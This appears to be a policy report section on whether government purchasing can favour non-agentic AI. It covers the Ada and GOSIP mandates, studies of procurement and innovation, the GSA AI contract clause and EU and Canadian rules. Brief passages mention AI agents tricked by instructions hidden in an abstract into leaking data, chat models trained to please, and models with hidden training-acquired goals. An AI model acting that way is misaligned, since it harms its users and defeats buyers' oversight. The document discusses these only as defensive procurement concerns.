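The Pentagon required Ada "where cost effective", which gave programme managers grounds to contest the requirement. Ada might save money over 20 years of maintenance, but a manager with a deadline could point to the immediate cost of training programmers and buying new tools. The Pentagon enforced the policy unevenly, and the policy caused many conflicts. Outside defence, programmers mostly chose C and later C++, so those languages had more tools and more people who knew them. As the commercial software industry grew, the Pentagon's preference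 mattered less to compiler companies and to students deciding what to learn.

Nextgov's *Report suggests DOD limit Ada use* (1996) called the Department of Defense's requirement to use Ada an "often unpopular mandate". In November 1996, the Council recommended that the department keep the requirement only for weapons and other warfighting software, and spend $15 million a year to maintain the language and its tools. Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible for the policy, ended the requirement altogether in the department's memo *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (29 April 1997).

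Some suppliers welcomed the end of the Ada requirement. An executive at a Canadian maker of military computer boards told the trade journalist Keller, "It's about time." Jerry Rudisin of Rational Software thought the change might even help Ada, since many software engineers disliked the language partly because it was compulsory.

Ada survived in fields where a software failure can kill people. Much of the software on the Boeing 777 airliner is in Ada, although the Pentagon's rule did not cover it. The National Research Council had noted that weapons software must be much more reliable and safe than most commercial software. Aircraft makers have similar needs, so they had their own reasons to choose a strict language. A non-agentic design might spread in the same way, from defence or health agencies to buyers such as hospitals, without reaching the much larger market for office software.

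### The networking standard that agencies could avoid

In the 1980s, computers from different makers often could not exchange data because each maker had its own protocols, the rules for sending and receiving data. Two sets of open protocols could solve this problem. An international committee was developing Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), while researchers with Pentagon funding had already built TCP/IP, the protocols of the internet.

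For a time governments backed the OSI networking protocols. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) describes how the Defense Department accepted advice in 1985 to move from its own TCP/IP to OSI. In 1988 the Commerce Department issued a purchasing rule, the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), which listed the OSI protocols that agencies had to buy. Businesses also had reason to expect to move to OSI, since the internet's government-subsidised backbone was closed to commercial traffic until 1992.

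The rule became mandatory on 15 August 1990. The revised *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stated that GOSIP "shall be used" when agencies acquired networking products or services with functions equivalent to GOSIP's. The head of an agency could grant a waiver if compliance would harm the agency's mission or cause a major financial loss that savings elsewhere in government did not offset. The agency had to explain each waiver in writing, send a copy to NIST, notify two congressional committees and publish the waiver in the Federal Register.

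Agencies had easy ways to avoid OSI under the GOSIP rule. *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990), published in the month the rule took effect, describes them. Vint Cerf had helped to design TCP/IP, and Kevin Mills worked at NIST. The rule covered new networks and major upgrades, so an agency could keep adding compatible devices to an old network. Agencies could also buy other protocols alongside OSI, and they needed no waiver if they judged that the rule did not apply. NIST had no power to enforce the rule.

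An agency could therefore buy an OSI product, leave it unused and run its network on TCP/IP. A history quoted by Auerbach (2022) in *GOSIP & compliance* reports that many network administrators kept their TCP/IP networks and pointed out that the rule covered only what they bought. Ricker (2022), also in *GOSIP & compliance*, adds that buyers called TCP/IP an "interim solution" and made vague plans to request money for OSI later. Ricker was repeating a colleague's account and advised caution, but the account fits what happened to sales.

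Worldwide spending on TCP/IP products reached $1.2 billion in 1991, compared with $550 million for OSI, according to Commerce Department estimates in NIST's *TCP/IP or OSI?* (1992). OSI had nearly a third of the combined spending, a respectable share for a new technology, and many governments outside the United States were also backing it. OSI suppliers had a market, but they were falling behind a competitor that customers could already use.

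TCP/IP had a head start because the government had paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. Suppliers could offer it without writing much of the software, and students learned it at university. OSI's committees had to get computer companies, telephone monopolies and national delegations to agree, and participants argued about details such as the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". When the committees could not choose between two basic designs for sending data, they included both as options, which made the standard larger and more complicated.

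OSI did have technical advantages. A TCP/IP address had 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses, while an OSI address had 160. In June 1992 NIST warned that TCP/IP was running out of addresses and expected OSI to replace it. A month later, hundreds of internet engineers rejected their leaders' proposal to consider an OSI protocol as a solution. They preferred to extend the system they had, and in 1996 they defined a new version with longer addresses. In 2013 the new version still carried only about 1 per cent of internet traffic. Despite the shortage of addresses, few users switched while their networks still worked.

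In 1993 NIST appointed a panel to reconsider the rule. The agency acknowledged in *New Panel to Address Federal Open Systems Compatibility* that fewer OSI products were on sale and that agencies had invested heavily in internet protocols. One panel member, Milo Medin, told internet engineers in March 1994 that convergence would come from "market forces, not Government fiat", according to NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides*. Medin worked on NASA's internet project, so he was not a neutral judge. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* removed the requirement in May 1995. The new text advised that agencies "should" use open, voluntary standards and named the internet's engineering body as one source.

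Parts of OSI survived. Teachers still use its seven-layer model to explain networks, and the certificates that web browsers use to identify secure sites come from its directory standards.

### What better drafting could have changed

Clearer writing would have helped the Orange Book most. The security centre could have kept the 1982 examples, listed the documents it wanted and published its interpretations before companies designed their products. It could also have made ratings easy to carry over to slightly changed versions. Companies would then have reached C2 faster and more cheaply. A buyer of non-agentic AI can make its requirements similarly clear by publishing a few sample products with the verdict on each, including difficult cases such as a screener that retries after an error.

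None of this would have created customers for A1 systems. The centre had published criteria, but no one had promised to buy systems that met them. A firm order for several thousand machines, like the Air Force's orders for Minuteman chips, might have saved Digital's project. But private buyers would still have had no use for the mandatory controls, and military users would still have found them awkward. Lipner concludes that the government was not a large enough market to fundamentally change how suppliers built their products.

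The Defense Department could have limited its Ada rule to weapons from the start. That would have avoided many of the arguments over exemptions and perhaps some of the resentment. But it would not have made Ada popular with commercial programmers, and the department would still have had to pay for tools that the wider market did not need.

GOSIP required agencies to buy OSI but not to use it, and it let them buy TCP/IP alongside it. A stricter rule would probably have collapsed sooner, because OSI still lacked finished standards for routing, network management and directories. Agencies that depended on the internet would have had good grounds for waivers, and if the government had refused those waivers, it would have cut its own scientists off from their colleagues.

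A better option was to specify the result the government wanted, by asking bidders to demonstrate that equipment from different makers worked together. The Air Force did so in the mid-1980s, when it sought bids for a large local network built from commercial products. Auerbach, who worked on the winning bid, recalls that the bidders built extensive test networks to show that their products worked together. Most used TCP/IP. The project collapsed after a legal protest by AT&T, but Auerbach thinks it helped make TCP/IP commercially viable.

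Specifying the result is harder for non-agentic AI than it was for networks. A network buyer could connect two machines and check whether they exchanged data, so it didn't matter which protocol became the standard. If a health agency asks only for accurate and safe drug reviews, a well-behaved agent can pass every test. That is fine if the agency cares only about the reviews, but people who worry about a model's goals would still need a requirement on its design. Design requirements are more likely than result requirements to fail when a competing product sells better.

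Many agencies could justify a waiver to buy an agent, and the hypothetical company with $40 billion in revenue would lose money on a separate version if waivers covered more than a third of public purchases. A government could set an expiry date for each waiver and also count purchases made in addition to the non-agentic product as exceptions. These measures would show how many agencies wanted to avoid the condition, but they wouldn't make agencies want the non-agentic product.

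## Statistical studies of public purchasing and innovation

In 2012, German companies whose public contracts included innovation work earned 26.5 per cent of their turnover from products and services introduced in the previous three years, compared with 8.4 per cent for companies with ordinary public contracts. Inventive companies are more likely to win contracts that include innovation work, so the difference of 18 percentage points should not all be credited to the contracts. *Public procurement as policy instrument for innovation* (Czarnitzki, Hünermund and Moshgbar, 2018) reports a difference of 8.7 points after adjusting for the companies' size, innovation spending, share of graduates and other characteristics.

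Statistical studies include the forgotten purchases that historical cases leave out. They also bear on two questions that the histories leave open: how often private buyers follow a public one, and whether a government does worse when it prescribes a design than when it asks for a result.

### Green buildings in California

The nonprofit US Green Building Council launched LEED, a rating for environmentally friendly buildings, in 1998. A developer registers a project and collects points for features ranging from bicycle racks to the clean-up of contaminated land. By 2008, 40 Californian cities had some kind of green-building rule. Most of the rules applied only to the city's own buildings. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, examined whether private developers followed them anyway.

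The cities with rules were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 of them with 180 cities that had no rule but had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among their cars. They used the Prius share as a sign of environmental preferences. The two groups were also similar in income, education and solar installations, although the researchers had not matched them on these.

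For each year that a city's rule had been in force, the city had 2.1 more private LEED registrations than its matches. This is a large effect, since the average total over the eight years of data was 7.4. The cities' own registrations rose by about 0.56 a year, so there were nearly four extra private projects for every extra public one.

Matching cannot rule out a hidden difference between cities, such as a mayor who passed the rule and also persuaded local developers to build green. A stricter test compares the change in registrations after each city's rule began with the change in the matched cities over the same years. The estimate for the 26 cities was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

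The evidence from neighbouring cities is firmer. Simcoe and Toffel found 80 cities that had no rule but bordered a city with one. Private registrations there were 0.15 a year higher, about 12 per cent of the average total, and the stricter test also showed a clear rise. Favours from the local planning office are unlikely to explain this, because these cities had not adopted the policy.

Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock in which developers were waiting for architects and builders who knew the standard, and architects and builders were waiting for clients who wanted it. To test this, they used rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the number of trained professionals without directly affecting developers. A developer has little reason to care about a distant city's rule, but an architect may work in both places. Where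 more of these distant cities had adopted rules, more professionals nearby had passed the LEED exam and private registrations were higher. The method fails if the distant rules also influenced developers in some other way, such as through regional news coverage.

Two other explanations fitted the data less well. If the rules had worked by making people aware of LEED, the effect should have been larger in greener cities. If they had worked by lowering suppliers' prices, it should have been larger in small cities with little competition. Neither pattern appeared in the data.

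Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where the government's share of purchases is small, private buyers gain little directly, or the technology is mature. Federal, state and local governments account for about 26 per cent of American spending on building maintenance and repair, while Anthropic gets roughly 1 per cent of its revenue from public bodies.

Few researchers have measured private demand this directly. Simcoe and Toffel describe one other example, a 2010 study by Kenneth Corts of government cars that can run on either petrol or ethanol. Where governments bought more of these cars, more local filling stations began to sell ethanol. Both studies concern local markets in which one group was waiting for another to invest. They show that spillovers to private buyers happen outside the famous stories, but two positive results are too few to show that spillovers are common.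 Researchers and journals may also prefer positive results, just as historians do.

### What suppliers do with public orders

More often, researchers have measured effects on suppliers. Slavtchev and Wiederhold (2016), in *Does the Technological Content of Government Demand Matter for Private R&D?*, studied federal purchases in the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1999 to 2009. They excluded research contracts and calculated how much of the remaining money went to high-tech industries. When the government moved a dollar from low-tech to high-tech purchases in a state, companies there spent about 21 cents more of their own money on research.

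The study mainly compares each state with itself in other years, after removing changes that affected the whole country. This accounts for permanent differences between states, such as California's large technology industry, but not for a local boom that raises both private research and high-tech sales to the government.

Slavtchev and Wiederhold therefore used seats on the Senate committee that controls federal spending as an instrument. Committee members like to win visible projects for their states, such as bridges and schools. These are mostly low-tech, so when a state gains a seat, the high-tech share of federal purchases there tends to fall. Seats usually open when a senator dies, retires or leaves the Senate, and seniority helps to decide who fills them, so the timing has little to do with research in the state. If private research falls after a state gains a seat, the change in purchases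 is a likely cause. The results supported the first estimate, although a senator on the committee could also affect private research in other ways, such as by winning grants for a local university.

The 21-cent estimate supports spending more on technology of any design, but it is little help in judging a purchase condition for non-agentic AI. Slavtchev and Wiederhold classed industries as high-tech by their share of scientific and technical staff, and an agency that buys a screener instead of an agent is still buying software. If the agency also moved $1 million from software to building repairs, the estimate would predict about $210,000 less private research.

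The German study is more relevant because it concerns the content of contracts. In 2009 Germany changed its procurement law to make clear that public buyers could use innovative features as selection criteria. Czarnitzki and colleagues used a survey of 3,410 companies, about a fifth of which had won a public contract between 2010 and 2012. Only 103 had a contract that included innovation work. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in the share of a company's turnover that came from new products, after accounting for research grants.

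| | All new products | New to the market | New only to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation work in a public contract | +7.4 | +1.3 (not significant) | +6.1 |
| Ordinary public contract | 0.0 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) | 0.0 (not significant) |
| Research grant | +7.1 | +2.2 | +4.9 |

Ordinary public contracts had no measurable effect on companies' sales of new products. Contracts that called for innovation helped companies sell products that were new to them but that competitors already offered. Czarnitzki and colleagues suggest that officials avoid radical products because they are blamed when a purchase fails and get little credit when it succeeds. Grants did more than contracts for products that were new to the market, possibly because companies choose their own projects when they apply for grants.

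That contrast is uncertain because the estimate of 1.3 points, based on only 103 companies, has a margin of error from about −1.5 to 4.1, which includes the 2.2 points for grants. Aschhoff and Sofka's earlier study of 1,149 German companies, which Czarnitzki and colleagues cite, did find higher sales of market novelties among companies that had innovated in response to public demand.

Czarnitzki and colleagues checked their main result in several ways. They paired each company whose contract included innovation work with a similar company that had an ordinary contract, and found an effect of 7.7 points. They also followed 1,310 companies over time. After 2009, companies with innovation contracts had yearly sales of new products about 52 per cent higher than predicted from their earlier sales and the trend at other companies.

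These checks make it less likely that the contracts merely went to better companies. They cannot show what the new law did, because it applied to the whole country at once and left no German companies for comparison. Some of the extra sales are also just the government's own purchases, since a contract that pays a company to develop a product gives it both a new product and a first customer. The researchers estimate that the contracts added €13 billion to sales of new products in 2012, but they do not know how much of this came from private buyers.

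### Open calls and narrow ones

Czarnitzki and colleagues use street lighting to show how a specification can leave room for invention. A city can ask for 280 street lights with 70-watt sodium lamps, or it can ask for a certain brightness on 18 streets, with lamps that last 100,000 hours and use 85 per cent less energy than the old ones. A maker of LED lamps could bid only for the second contract. However, the researchers' survey did not record which kind of wording each contract used, so it cannot show how much the wording matters.

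The US Air Force provides a better test through competitions in which small firms apply for money to develop technology. Traditionally, each competition has had a narrow topic, such as a durable conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 the Air Force added open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought it might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two types of competition using 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme before.

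Their method compares firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly missed one. Three evaluators score each proposal separately, and the budget determines how many proposals win. Suppose there is money for 20 of 50 proposals. The firms in 20th and 21st place are probably about equally good, but only one of them gets an award. If, across many competitions, the firms just above the cutoff later do better than those just below it, the award is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It is the most convincing of the designs here because it comes closest to assigning awards at random.

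Winning an open competition raised a firm's chance of later getting a regular military contract by 11.4 percentage points, of attracting venture capital by 12 points, and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a narrow competition improved none of these. It may have made firms more likely to win further awards from the same programme, which the Air Force regards as a sign of dependence. The narrow awards did worse despite being larger, at about $150,000 each compared with $50,000 for open ones.

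The margins of error are wide, roughly 2 to 21 points for military contracts. Open competitions also attracted younger firms and more firms from places such as Silicon Valley, so the type of applicant could explain part of the difference. To check this, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a narrow competition before trying an open one. For these firms, winning an open award raised the chance of a regular military contract by about 15 points. They also compared the narrow topics with each other, using the variety of proposals to measure how much freedom each topic left. Winners in the looser topics produced more patents, and more original ones, than those in the tightest topics.

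This is good evidence that very narrow requests discourage invention, but it doesn't settle whether prescribing a design is worse than asking for a result, because the comparison is between naming a problem and letting firms choose one. Many of the narrow topics asked for a result. One, for example, called for a way to measure the health of certain electrical materials and left the method to the firm.

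Howell and colleagues also measured outcomes for the firms, not whether the Air Force solved the problem it had named. The narrow competition succeeded if the Air Force got a good replacement for silver paint, even if nobody patented anything or raised venture capital. Similarly, a health agency might get exactly the limited screener it asked for without changing what the supplier sells to others.

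### When requirements become too long

The way officials choose the winner of a tender can also discourage innovation. *Additional Award Criteria in Public Procurement Tenders and Firms’ Innovation Performance Heterogeneity* (Krieger, Strecke and Prüfer, 2026) combined the same German company survey with official records of European tenders and compared each company with itself over time. When companies had recently won contracts on price alone, their turnover was 11.7 per cent lower from new products and 4.7 per cent higher from established ones.

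Other award criteria, such as quality or environmental performance, were associated with more innovation, but the association weakened and then reversed as the lists of criteria grew longer. Between 18.5 and 27.4 per cent of the companies that won tenders with such criteria faced lists beyond the turning point. The researchers think long lists make bids expensive to prepare and lead companies to concentrate on formal requirements.

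These are associations, and the causation could be reversed. A company that has stopped developing new products may turn to price-only tenders because it can still win them. Krieger and colleagues also measured the lists by counting words, and ten clear limits can have the same count as one rambling paragraph. Still, the result fits the experience with the Orange Book, whose evaluators kept suppliers busy with documents that did not help their developers.

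*Public Procurement, the Nature of Innovation, and Growth* (Arrieta Vidal and Zavala, 2026) reports a small negative association between public purchasing in general and innovation. German companies that depended more on public contracts were less likely to introduce products new to the market, by 0.2 percentage points for a typical difference in dependence. Arrieta Vidal and Zavala suggest that contracts may reward companies for meeting a specification instead of inventing something. A difference this small would matter little to any one buyer, but it contradicts the idea that public demand encourages innovation whatever the contract requires.

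### What carries over to non-agentic AI

No government in these studies asked suppliers to remove something that private customers valued. Green buildings often made money for their owners. Simcoe and Toffel cite research that found a rent premium of 3 to 5 per cent for LEED buildings, while the extra design work and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a typical 50,000-square-foot project. If such a building rented for $30 a square foot, a 3 per cent premium would bring in $45,000 a year, enough to cover that cost in the first year, though not the cost of better materials. By contrast, a frontier developer that removed agency from its main model would lose revenue every year.

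A construction company can also put up one LEED building and an ordinary one next door, so each private registration in California was a decision about a single project and did not require a company to change everything it built. The equivalent in AI is a private customer choosing a non-agentic version while the developer keeps selling agents to everyone else. The Californian evidence is some reason to expect such choices, at least from hospitals and other customers with needs like those of public buyers, but it is no reason to expect a developer to redesign its main product.

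The market for frontier AI is also much more concentrated than the building market in California, where thousands of developers, architects and builders made separate decisions and a city's rule could influence some of them without persuading the rest. A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and each sells largely the same models everywhere. If those few companies refuse a purchase condition, the government may have no other supplier to turn to, so private buyers could not follow its lead.

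The growth in trained professionals may be the easiest part of the Californian result to reproduce. A hospital that wants a non-agentic screener needs someone who can inspect the scaffolding and test the limits, and few people will learn this until customers ask for it. Regular public purchases would give them a reason to start, and private buyers could then hire the same inspectors. LEED had the advantage of a cheap exam, which cost about $350 in 2004. Checking that a product makes one model call per record might take similarly modest training, but auditing how a frontier model acquired its goals would take rare skills.

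The Air Force results suggest that a tender should fix the limits that matter for safety and leave the rest open. The health agency could forbid tools, memory and extra model calls, and let bidders decide which kind of model to use and how to find relevant trials. A completely open call would be a mistake, however. Howell and colleagues think open competitions worked largely because firms could adapt products they were already developing for private customers, and in AI many of those products are agents. Limiting agentic features gives up some of that advantage. The health agency could at least keep its list of requirements short, so suppliers do not have to spend most of their effort on documents.

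The AI industry changes quickly, which makes slow effects harder to count on. The Air Force researchers waited at least three years after the last award before measuring results, and the Californian data cover eight years. Private customers for AI might move on to very different products before a comparable effect appears.

Supplier size may also matter. Krieger and Zipperer (2022) found that German companies that won tenders with environmental criteria were on average 20 percentage points more likely to introduce greener products. The effect came from small and medium-sized companies, and the result for larger ones was not statistically significant. The Air Force programme was open only to small firms. Its winners could show investors that a large customer was interested, and Howell and colleagues believe this helped them raise money. A small company selling non-agentic AI could use a public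 contract in the same way, but it would still have to persuade investors that private customers would choose its product over an agent.

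## AI contract rules in force and how buyers enforce them

The American government's standard contract clause for language models explicitly covers agentic systems but does not limit how agentic they can be. The General Services Administration (GSA) issued the clause, numbered 552.239-7001 in its acquisition regulation (GSAR), in late September 2026 and made it compulsory in new contracts from 19 October. GSA published two earlier drafts for comment, so readers can see which terms suppliers resisted and how much the government conceded.

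### What the clause requires

The clause applies when the government buys a product that handles government data and has a language model as a material feature. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, lists chatbots, agentic systems and AI-enabled document tools among these products. A contractor that uses a model only inside its own business is normally exempt. A federal health agency would therefore get the same basic terms whether it bought a screening tool that only gives answers or an agent that writes whole drug reviews.

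Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that buyers can run their own automated tests on the model and suspend its use at any time. They can test for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else the government chooses. A buyer could therefore check a screener for hidden memory by planting a code word and looking for it in later answers. But the right to test does not itself limit the product's autonomy. If the code word appeared, the buyer could stop using the screener, but it could claim a breach only if another part of the contract banned memory.

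Suppliers must report any material change that weakens the model's safeguards or behavioural limits, increases bias, or makes its answers less truthful. They must do so within seven calendar days of identifying the problem. If a supplier updated a model on 1 March and noticed on 20 March that it had become easier to trick, the notice would be due by 27 March. By then, staff would have used the weaker model for nearly four weeks.

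A supplier might not have to give notice of an update that makes a product more agentic. If an office assistant gained the ability to send emails, for example, the supplier could argue that no safeguard had weakened because the assistant still followed all its old rules. The health agency's sample specification avoids this argument by requiring notice of every change.

Replacing a model triggers a longer process. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for private buyers, explains that the supplier must make reasonable efforts to provide the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. That is enough time for most tests. At the carvedilol screener's speed, a run of 3,000 records would take about 13 hours. But the 210,000 trials needed to show a very low breach rate would take 37 days, unless the agency ran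 several copies at once.

One term that deals specifically with agents requires the supplier to summarize what the system did between the request and the answer, including which models it used and which sources it retrieved. An inspector could use this summary to count the steps an agent took. However, the duty covers only steps that the system performs and records, and if a required function is missing when the contract starts, the supplier can offer its best efforts to build it. Zava points out that, under the clause, the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". It would reveal little about any goals the model acquired in training.

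The limits on data use have a side benefit for people who worry about those goals. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), barred suppliers from using government data, including staff feedback that contained it, to train or improve their models for other customers. Such a ban would keep some government feedback out of the training that teaches chat models to please, but ratings from private customers would still go into it. The final clause lets hosting, support and maintenance companies see government data only as far as the contract requires. When the contract ends, the supplier must delete the data and any model weights it fine-tuned for the government.

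Subcontractors must accept the clause if they handle government data while designing, running or monitoring the model. The main contractor must make its best efforts to vet them and must report a material violation within 72 hours. A small firm that sells evidence-review software might rent its model from a frontier developer. If the developer processes the agency's records on its own servers, the developer must accept the clause. If the firm instead downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the model's developer never sees the records and owes the agency nothing, including any explanation of how it trained the model.

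### From the first draft to the final text

GSA circulated the first draft in March 2026 and planned to add it to its Multiple Award Schedule, the standing contracts from which agencies order commercial products. Suppliers objected, and GSA postponed the change. On 17 June it published a revised draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It accepted comments until 3 August and received more than 75.

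Several law firms and trade associations described the June changes. Jenner's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) covers the narrower scope, and Letson, Fuentes and Delmare's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026) explains how the duties extend down the supply chain. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists new protections for contractors. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed a softer approach to foreign ownership. The table combines these accounts with the March text and the reports on the final clause.

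| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI sold to the government or used in its contracts | Language models that process government data, with some common commercial products exempt | Language-model products that the government buys, including agents and document tools |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Screening according to risk | Foreign-control terms need not extend to fully open models |
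| Supply chain | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Duties extend to developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties extend only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Cost of removing a product after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

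Some of the changes closely match what commenters requested. The chip maker Nvidia, which had defended open models, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause applies that rule to subcontractors. Nvidia did not get everything it wanted, because the foreign-control terms exempt fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data, but still cover models with only their weights published.

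Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, had proposed a test for when information about the government's use of AI needs protection. The final clause uses nearly the same criteria, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026).

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell commercial products to the government, objected to the duty to reveal an AI system's intermediate steps. It argued that contractors often run a model they did not build and cannot make its developer disclose those steps (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The March draft had required a reason for each choice of model, and links and excerpts for every source, but the final duty covers only what the system records.

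The evidence that the comments led to the changes is circumstantial. GSA (2026) announced with the March draft that it would consider comments but not formally respond to them, so it did not publicly explain individual changes. However, a spokesperson later confirmed that the revised clause reflected the agency's discussions with industry.

Palantir, which sells data software to the government, made the most sweeping request. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that GSA lacked the authority to write a government-wide rule and that a platform company cannot take responsibility for another company's model. GSA kept the rule and left the main contractor responsible for carrying it out.

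The right to test, the seven-day notice and the overlap between old and new models all remain, with little change since March. Suppliers must now make best efforts to provide the tools for testing, where before they had an absolute duty to provide them, but the government can suspend a product more freely. In general, GSA conceded most on terms that would have made suppliers vouch for models they do not control, and least on terms where the government would do the work itself.

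This is encouraging for limits that a buyer can check, such as a ban on tools or a maximum number of model calls, but discouraging for the request in the health agency's specification that bidders disclose what each stage of training rewarded. Even the March draft called for only existing commercial documentation, and the June draft added an exception for trade secrets, which a frontier developer would presumably claim for its training rewards.

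Terms on how a supplier trains its model have fared worst so far. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and the March draft accordingly demanded a neutral, nonpartisan tool. GSA later cut the list of principles. Suppliers must now use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model to be accurate and objective when people ask for facts, and to acknowledge uncertainty. Tillipman thinks the changes show that the original requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. GSA weakened that term even though it was based on an executive order. A condition against rewarding a model in training for the effects of its answers would be at least as hard to test, and no such order supports it.

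The March draft also prohibited an AI system from refusing a task because of its supplier's discretionary policies. This resembled the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted lawful use in its dispute with Anthropic. Although the government wanted frontier models to behave differently, GSA added that the rule did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights.

Terms can change again after publication. The March draft let the parties to an individual order revise the provisions on data, privacy, portability and notice of changes, but not the testing rights. The law firm Bradley (2026) advised companies to analyse the clause and seek changes before accepting it, because they probably can't afterwards. A federal buyer that wants to keep the seven-day notice would also have to defend it in its own negotiations.

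### What other rules ask for

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memoranda on AI, M-25-21 and M-25-22, which bind federal agencies but not their suppliers. For high-impact uses, such as decisions about a person's benefits or medical care, agencies must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects and ensure that people can intervene. M-25-22, which covers purchasing, adds protection for government data and measures against dependence on a single supplier.

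The European Union's AI Act also bases its rules on how a system is used. If a public body wants to use AI to help decide who receives benefits, the supplier must test and document the system and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. The public body must assign trained staff to do this, keep the system's logs and assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these rules for high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for uses like this one. A buyer that wants the protections earlier can put them in its contract using the EU's voluntary model clauses, which have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI.

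Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies when federal departments use software to make or help make administrative decisions about people or businesses. Departments complete a questionnaire that assigns each system one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. Departments that use proprietary software must keep the right to access and test it.

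| Rule | Disclosure | Testing | Human approval | Limits on autonomy | Non-agentic design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Yes | The government may test | No | No | No |
| White House memoranda | Yes | Before high-impact uses | Oversight of high-impact uses | Fail-safes where practicable | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Yes | Yes | Oversight, with approval only in special cases | People must be able to stop the system | No |
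| EU model clauses, full version | Yes | Yes | Oversight | As in the Act | No |
| Canadian directive | Yes | Yes | Final decision at the two highest levels | Through the approval rule | No |

None of these rules requires a non-agentic design. Canada's directive comes closest to limiting autonomy, but it governs the decision rather than the software, so an agent could search an applicant's records, contact other departments, weigh the evidence and draft a refusal, as long as an official made the final decision. The drug reviews would probably fall outside the directive, because a summary of medical evidence is not an administrative decision about anyone.

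Australia's addendum on agentic AI leaves each agency to decide whether a task needs agentic behaviour. An agency could decide that it doesn't and write its specification accordingly.

### When a specification shuts out competitors

Procurement law exists partly to stop officials from writing a specification that only a favoured company can meet. A ban on agents would exclude many products, so their makers could challenge it.

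A US agency can include restrictive conditions in a contract only as far as its needs require or the law authorises. A company that thinks a specification is too narrow can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) before the deadline for bids. The agency then has to show that the restriction is reasonable. A general concern about where AI development is heading would be a weak defence, because the agency has to explain what it needs from this particular purchase.

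The EU's 2014 procurement directive requires specifications to give bidders equal access and not to create unjustified obstacles to competition. The Court of Justice applied this strictly in January 2025, after the Belgian network operator Fluvius asked for sewer pipes made of stoneware or concrete and DYKA, which makes plastic pipes, sued. The court ruled that buyers who name a material must normally accept equivalents, unless the material follows inevitably from what the contract is for.

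The maker of a tightly controlled agent could make the same argument as the maker of plastic pipes. Suppose the health agency forbids agents because someone might hide instructions in an abstract and trick the software into leaking data. The maker could reply that its agent is just as safe because it has no network access and can write to only one table. If leaks were the agency's only stated concern, it would have difficulty rejecting that reply and would end up with bounded AI, which might be all it needs.

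A buyer that still wants an answer-only product should therefore derive its requirements from the task. The health agency could justify a ban on memory by explaining that it needs to reproduce each screening decision separately, which it couldn't do if the product carried information from one record to the next. The agency could also use its market research to show that several companies can comply. This is plausible for limits on tools and memory because suppliers can switch those features off. The agency should describe the features it needs rather than name a design such as Scientist AI, and it should publish a test that an equivalent product could pass.

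A mandatory condition on the training objective would be much harder to defend, since it might leave one bidder or none. European buyers can award a contract without competition if, for technical reasons, only one company can do the work, but not if the buyer caused this by artificially narrowing the requirements. Writing a specification around LawZero's future Predictor and then awarding LawZero the contract could easily fail that test.

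Giving bidders extra points for how a model was trained is safer. The directive allows award criteria about how a supplier produces what it sells, even if the process leaves no trace in the finished product. The criteria must relate to the purchase, however, and can't cover a company's general policy. A European health agency could therefore reward a bidder for the training of the model it offers, but not reward a developer for no longer selling agents to other customers. As a result, buyers largely can't use ordinary tenders to make a developer redesign its main product, although the developer could still choose to for commercial reasons.

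A legislature could remove some of these obstacles. American procurement law allows restrictions that another law authorises, such as the requirement to use Ada. But a law on non-agentic AI would probably need exceptions, as the Ada law did, and agencies could use them to keep buying agents.

### Why buyers struggle to enforce their terms

Many AI purchases skip the stage where a buyer could insert a condition. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI procurement in seven American cities. They found that cities often acquire AI without conventional tendering, and that decades-old purchasing laws and habits still affect which AI a city buys and who has power over it afterwards.

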